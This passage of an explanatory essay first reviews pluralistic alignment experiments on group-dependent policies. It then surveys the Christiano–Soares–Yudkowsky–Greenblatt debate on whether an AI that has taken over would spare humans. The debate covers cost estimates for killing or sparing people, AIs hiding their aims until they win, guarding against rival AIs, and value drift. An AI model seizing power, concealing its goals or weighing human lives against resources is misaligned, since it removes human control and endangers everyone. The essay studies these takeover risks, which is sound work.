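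Their algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and answers a user with a mixture of her groups' policies. After each comparison, it updates the policies of all the groups that contain the rater. They prove that the final policy approaches the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, with only one comparison per rater. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so it is about ten times higher when that group has 1% of users than when it has 10%.

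Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They evaluated six overlapping groups, including one that contained everyone, and simulated the comparisons from the ratings. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single policy for that group.

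| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that trained one policy for everyone served the worst-off group less well than a random choice did. The policy that depended on groups had the lowest distortion in every group, so it did not leave the majority worse off in these tests. The random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were false.

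The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so a developer who picked groups less well might see smaller gains. The approach also requires the model to know the user's groups when it answers. It can't settle cases that need one answer for everyone, such as the wording of a public notice.

### From test raters to deployed models

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied pluralistic methods, or methods from social choice theory, to widely available models. The language models in the experiments above had at most seven billion parameters, and most of the raters were other language models. Simulated raters may make the problem look easier than it is. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm sorted every simulated user into the right group within four rounds, but it was given the number of groups, two,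 and each user followed a fixed description. By contrast, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries whose preferences depended on context. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites evidence that people's preferences vary much more than language models' responses.

The coffee and film tests used real people's preferences, but the coffee test had only four options and the film test twenty, while a chatbot can give a practically unlimited number of answers to a question. The size of the trade-offs in these tests may therefore be a poor guide to their size in a deployed model. However, the formula for the trained policy implies that a weaker penalty favours answers with higher rewards in any model that reaches the optimum. Developers sometimes stop training early, which leaves the policy closer to where it started.

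*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone claiming pluralism must state whose preferences define success. Even a perfectly proportional method reflects the preferences of the raters, who may differ from the users. If a group makes up 10% of users but 2% of raters, a proportional method gives it 2% of the weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained with RLHF shifted towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious people less.

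Whether it is a mistake to give minority raters a small weight depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence, for instance about which answers are harmful, from raters who have authority, like a small legislature. Proportional representation suits raters with authority, but when raters supply evidence, having a wide range of them matters more, and one person who recognises a slur that the others miss should count for more than one vote.

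*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a non-negotiable floor before any attempt at representation, and accepts that this excludes a vast array of actual human preferences. Such a floor has lexical priority over proportional shares, so a minority whose preferred answers fall below it gets none of them, however many raters it has. The choice of who sets the floor can therefore matter more to that minority than the choice of aggregation rule.

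## Whether an AI's slight concern for humans would protect them

People who train a language model can change their method if it serves a minority badly. Some researchers worry about a later situation where AI systems have seized power and people get only what those systems choose to give them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that even if such an AI cared mostly about other things, a very slight concern for humans could well be enough to keep people alive. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt it, mainly because they think few kinds of slight concern would be enough.

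### What each side claims

Neither side disputes that an AI with no concern for humans, and no other reason to spare them, would probably kill them. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the AI could burn plants and animals for fuel, and that the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun. Humans might also build a rival AI, and killing them could be easier than guarding against that. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses exist because some people like having them around.

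Christiano considers an AI that cares about humans, but only a tiny amount. In a comment on Soares's essay, he estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. The main gain would be speed, since he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's industrial growth by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

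In a longer exchange with Soares that year, Christiano measured an agent's "kindness" by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively use much more than a millionth of their resources this way. An AI could therefore be a million times less kind than humans and still use a trillionth of its resources to help them.

He still puts the chance of a takeover killing billions at about 50%, but he thinks indifference is a less likely cause than war between AIs, killing people in order to win, or preferences that conflict with human survival. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with his comment "approximately in full".

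Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying weak agents' preferences "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully solving *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend.

Yudkowsky argues only that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth merely because it would lose little by doing so. The Earth blocks about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell around the Sun would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford to. Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate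 would have been right. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that Arnault's wealth explains very little about what he buys unless we also know what he wants. An AI that did want to keep people alive wouldn't need the resources of a large solar system, since 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would power every human body.

This refutes the claim that we are safe because the solar system is big, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who assumes that the AI has a slight wish to spare people and asks how strong that wish must be to protect them.

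Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish an AI with partly humanlike values from one with all human values at a low weight. In the second case, the human values would take effect once the AI's other aims were saturated. An AI with every human value except a love of novelty, for example, might repeat the same "best" day forever. Giving its values more weight would not help, because novelty would still be missing.

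The arguments below concern the AI's own preferences. Both sides mostly leave out *acausal trade*, the idea that an AI might spare humans as part of an implicit bargain with civilisations it cannot contact.

### The price of sparing people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, the AI would lose access to some galaxies during the delay, but only a tiny fraction of them.

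| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's guess at the cost, as a share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth |
| People, but not the environment | Less than preserving the environment |
| People only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains | About a trillionth, possibly less |

An AI that maximises a weighted sum will keep humans alive only if the weight it gives to their survival is larger than what it would lose on its other objectives, as with the objectives that need few resources discussed under saturating utilities. If the weight is large enough for the AI to keep uploads but not living bodies, it will scan people's brains and let the bodies die. Greenblatt counts this as death unless people consent or would accept it on reflection. Christiano agrees that the distinction matters if the weight is a trillionth, but he doesn't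 think people would have to die if it is a billionth.

These estimates apply to a patient AI that has already taken over. Suppose instead that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. Sparing them would then reduce its expected resources by about 1%, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt therefore thinks that very slight concern would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin argues that humans would fight back and that passive deaths from industrial growth are unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

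An impatient AI would also give up more by protecting humans. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, starting its plans a month late loses about 0.4% of their value, which is about four million times a billionth of that value. However, Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

After a takeover, the remaining risk to the AI is that people build a competitor. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building a monitoring system they couldn't subvert. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman adds that running several superintelligent guards for each person would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses. If Christiano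 and Shulman are right, slight concern could be enough for a secure AI to spare humans, even though it would be far too weak to protect them from an AI that was still fighting for control.

### Whether training would produce any concern

Christiano thinks humans, the only intelligent minds we know well, give kindness a weight of more than a millionth. He finds it strange that Soares and Yudkowsky are, as he reads them, 90% confident that an AI would give it less than a trillionth. One objection is that humans are picking out one of their own quirks and expecting to find it elsewhere. Christiano accepts this objection for a love of art. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so the question doesn't depend on what humans happen to be like.

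Yudkowsky has attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of human history. For example, humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track them exactly, and used empathy to understand one another. Christiano thinks a long list makes kindness elsewhere more likely, since each item seems to contribute separately. Suppose each of ten such causes has an independent 10% chance of having a counterpart in an AI. The AI then has a 65% chance of being slightly kind if any one cause is enough, but a one in ten billion chance if all ten are needed.

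Yudkowsky makes a similar argument that a utility function with a hundred pieces probably contains an open-ended one. Someone who accepts both arguments should expect an AI to have a large open-ended component and a small component of kindness, so human survival would depend on how much keeping humans alive would set back the AI's other goals. In both arguments, though, the pieces may not be independent.

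How AIs learn gives each side some support. AIs imitate people who are known to be kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. Christiano thinks these pressures are at least as strong as the ones that made humans kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can act nicely 95% of the time without being 95% nice. They also suspect that the human tendency to care a little about almost any concept is a quirk related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

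One opposing argument that Christiano found compelling is that evolution shaped human kindness before humans were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, which could eventually remove its kindness. He thinks the argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage during training. Another participant said Christiano had persuaded them to put the chance of kindness in evolved aliens somewhat above 5%, but they still considered it unlikely in AIs, partly because of the argument about continued training.

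*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that a takeover would be evidence that developers had failed to give the AI the values they wanted. Because of this selection effect, we should expect an AI that seizes power to care less about humans than AIs in general do. But a takeover would be weaker evidence against the AI giving humans a trillionth of its concern than against it giving them a tenth, because a failed attempt to instil human values could easily leave a trace of them.

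Researchers could make the dispute less speculative by training models on tasks where helping a weaker agent lowers the model's score, then checking whether any help survives long training. Christiano's view would become more plausible if the models kept helping. If the help quickly disappeared, that would support the argument about continued training. No experiment could directly measure a sacrifice as small as a trillionth, so researchers would have to extrapolate from much larger ones.

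### What the AI would care about

An AI that wants people to get what they want still has to interpret that aim. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine several interpretations. The AI might grant any wish within an energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all animals equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

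Christiano thinks such examples make the target look smaller than it is. When a creature hates the help it is offered, an ordinarily kind person tries something else. To avoid killing the creature, the helper needs to respect its autonomy, but doesn't need a theory of what it would want if it were wiser. Another participant added that a helper worried about doing harm can leave the creature alone.

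Soares replied that he had in mind a gradual process in which creatures agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He says that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, that some might commit to them permanently if they had the power, and that an AI that only granted requests would let them.

The two sides partly apply different standards. Christiano asks whether people would survive, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future. People stay alive for a long time in several of their examples, so the examples are better evidence for their claim than against human survival. But they also think even a small reserve of happy humans is unlikely.

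Soares changed his mind somewhat during the exchange with Christiano. He had guessed that there were so many ways of caring about weak agents that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on this. By the end he gave more credence to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people around but warp them to suit its preferences. He accepted that preferences about existing agents might be common enough to give this a chance of at least one in 1,000, but didn't settle on a figure.

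One test would put a model in charge of simulated creatures whose wishes conflict with its view of what is good for them. If the model accepted their refusals without being specifically trained to, this would support Christiano's idea that respect for autonomy is a natural part of caring. If it led them step by step into a condition they had rejected, Soares's concern would look more realistic.

### From slight caring to a slight share

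Christiano defines kindness as a share of resources, but an AI that gives humans a small weight might not give them any share, as in the earlier examples with linear utilities. A critic of Greenblatt raised this problem in 2025. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless she wants variety, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like humans slightly but like an extra galaxy much more. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a billionth of them would be about four.

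A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use as it likes. The commenter thinks this AI would slow its expansion to spare humans. It values each life at a thousandth of a star, so eight billion people are worth 8 million stars to it, and it would certainly give up the Sun to spare them. But if each of the four billion galaxies has a hundred billion stars, the total is 4 × 10²⁰, and 8 million stars are only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that. This is roughly the share of resources Greenblatt estimates uploads would require, so unless the true requirement is far below his estimates, the AI would let everyone die.

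Greenblatt replied to the critic that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. By slight caring he means a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks people often care in this way. For example, even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it. The critic accepted that Greenblatt's description fits some human behaviour, but thought the description fits a generic AI trained by trial and error badly.

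Greenblatt's definition avoids the fallacy, but it requires a more specific kind of concern, which is perhaps less likely to arise. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that it might arise if an AI trained on human culture learned to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. This respect would give the AI no reason to create humans, but would stop it from harming those it found. It works more like a constraint than a term in a sum, so it wouldn't count for less in a larger universe.

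Researchers could test for this difference by giving a model budgets of very different sizes. Spending a fixed share on a weak group would support Greenblatt, while spending a fixed amount would support his critic. The choices would need to be part of long plans, because a quick answer may be misleading. The critic imagines a model that chooses at random, with higher odds for the options it prefers. If it has a 1% chance of choosing to preserve the Earth at each step, and must do so ten times in a row, the Earth's chance of surviving is 10⁻²⁰.

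An agent can also fail to carry out a minor aim for practical reasons. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do well at tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better placed to pursue them, and considers it unlikely that such an AI would care slightly about humans but never act on it.

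### When larger preferences interfere

Even if an AI devotes resources to a small concern for humans, its other preferences can affect what that concern achieves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with nature conservation. People want to preserve wild animals, but if they had the technology, many would change parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked preserving humans would probably want to change them too. In a reply to Christiano, one writer says they might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship.

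If edited humans satisfy the small concern as well as unedited ones, the AI's choice between them will depend on its larger preferences, just as the council's choice of a ramp for its library depended on cost. If the concern includes people's consent, editing them against their will no longer satisfies it. Whether larger preferences distort the outcome therefore depends largely on what would satisfy the small concern. This makes it hard to accept Christiano's view about what the AI would care about and also expect heavy editing.

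Larger preferences can also oppose the small one directly. Humans probably spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat, milk and eggs. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that factory farming exists because animals are useful, whereas a technologically mature AI would have no use for humans. On that view, the AI would not treat humans badly as a side effect of using them, and its slight concern could be enough for them to survive.

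But an AI might also have small preferences that harm humans. The critic who compared peaches with apples asks why we should expect a slight wish to preserve people instead of a slight wish to make the Earth more beautiful or more law-abiding, either of which might involve killing everyone. Greenblatt accepts that this could happen, but notes that keeping people alive elsewhere would take few resources. He estimates about an 8% chance that an AI's active wish to kill or drastically change people would cause many deaths, and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction. A study of small concerns in trained models would therefore need to look for harmful ones as well as kind ones.

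### Competition and reflection

Slight concern also has to last if it is to protect humans. If many AIs compete and build successors, those that spend anything on humans may lose ground to those that don't. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster barely increases the total resources, but it can give one side a much larger share of them.

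An AI that expects this can hide its minor aims until it has won, then fulfil them. This works for an aim such as building a monument, but people the AI neglects during the war will be dead by then. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. In that case, competition would do little to remove whatever concern the winner had. Soares therefore considers unlikely what Christiano sees as the main cause of death, although Soares is more pessimistic about survival.

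Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. He thinks the idea of respecting the preferences of existing weak agents will stop making sense to an AI that thinks about it hard enough, because "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" may all turn out to be confused concepts. Similarly, someone in an earlier age might have been shocked to hear that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those future people kept their values but stopped believing that the gods existed. Habryka expects that even he, on reflection, may give no special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022.

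Christiano does not believe that humans would abandon 99% of their kindness towards existing agents if they had time to reflect, and Greenblatt finds it implausible that most humans would choose to let people die who wanted to live. Another participant replied to Habryka that an agent won't knowingly put itself through a process whose result would horrify it. An AI with some kindness would therefore steer its development towards something recognisably kind.

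Habryka answered that he expected to endorse the result of his own reflection, but not necessarily the result of an AI's reflection or even that of many other humans. I think this weakens the reply without fully answering it. An AI that protects its concern from change preserves its own idea of kindness, which may differ from ours. But if the concern includes a firm objection to killing people who want to live, the AI has a reason to avoid developing in any way that would remove that objection.

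*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that human survival depends on whether AIs can prevent unintended changes to their own values and those of their descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect even a correct form of slight concern to last once an AI begins to reflect and modify itself. Researchers could study this by letting models repeatedly revise their own guidelines or choose training data for their successors, then checking whether a minor concern persisted. It would be encouraging if the concern lasted a few rounds, but that couldn't show what would happen to a far more intelligent system.

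### How the estimates combine

Greenblatt calls his figures speculative, and they assume that a takeover has happened:

| Cause | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth does not cause extinction | No separate figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

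Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. His earlier estimates were higher. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%.

His figure for industrial growth depends heavily on whether the AI has any motive to spare people. He gives an 85% chance that it does and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, so people have about a 70% chance of being spared for this reason. The 85% includes motives that come from deals with other powerful beings. In a later comment, he put the chance that the AI itself would be slightly kind in the required sense at roughly 50%. If we count only that kindness and keep his 20% chance of failure, the chance of being spared falls to 40%. A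 commenter on his notes gives only a 1% chance that training would produce a suitable concern, which would leave less than a 1% chance of being spared.

Changing the 20% to 10% or 40% would matter much less than changing the probability that the concern exists from 1% to 50%. But the critic who compared peaches with apples would also reject the 20%. He thinks small motives fail by default and matter only if the AI has some additional feature, such as diminishing returns.

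Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do now. Even if slight concern saved everyone alive today, humans would still lose control of nearly everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely outcome of the current course of AI development, with people living well on a tiny share of the resources they could have had.
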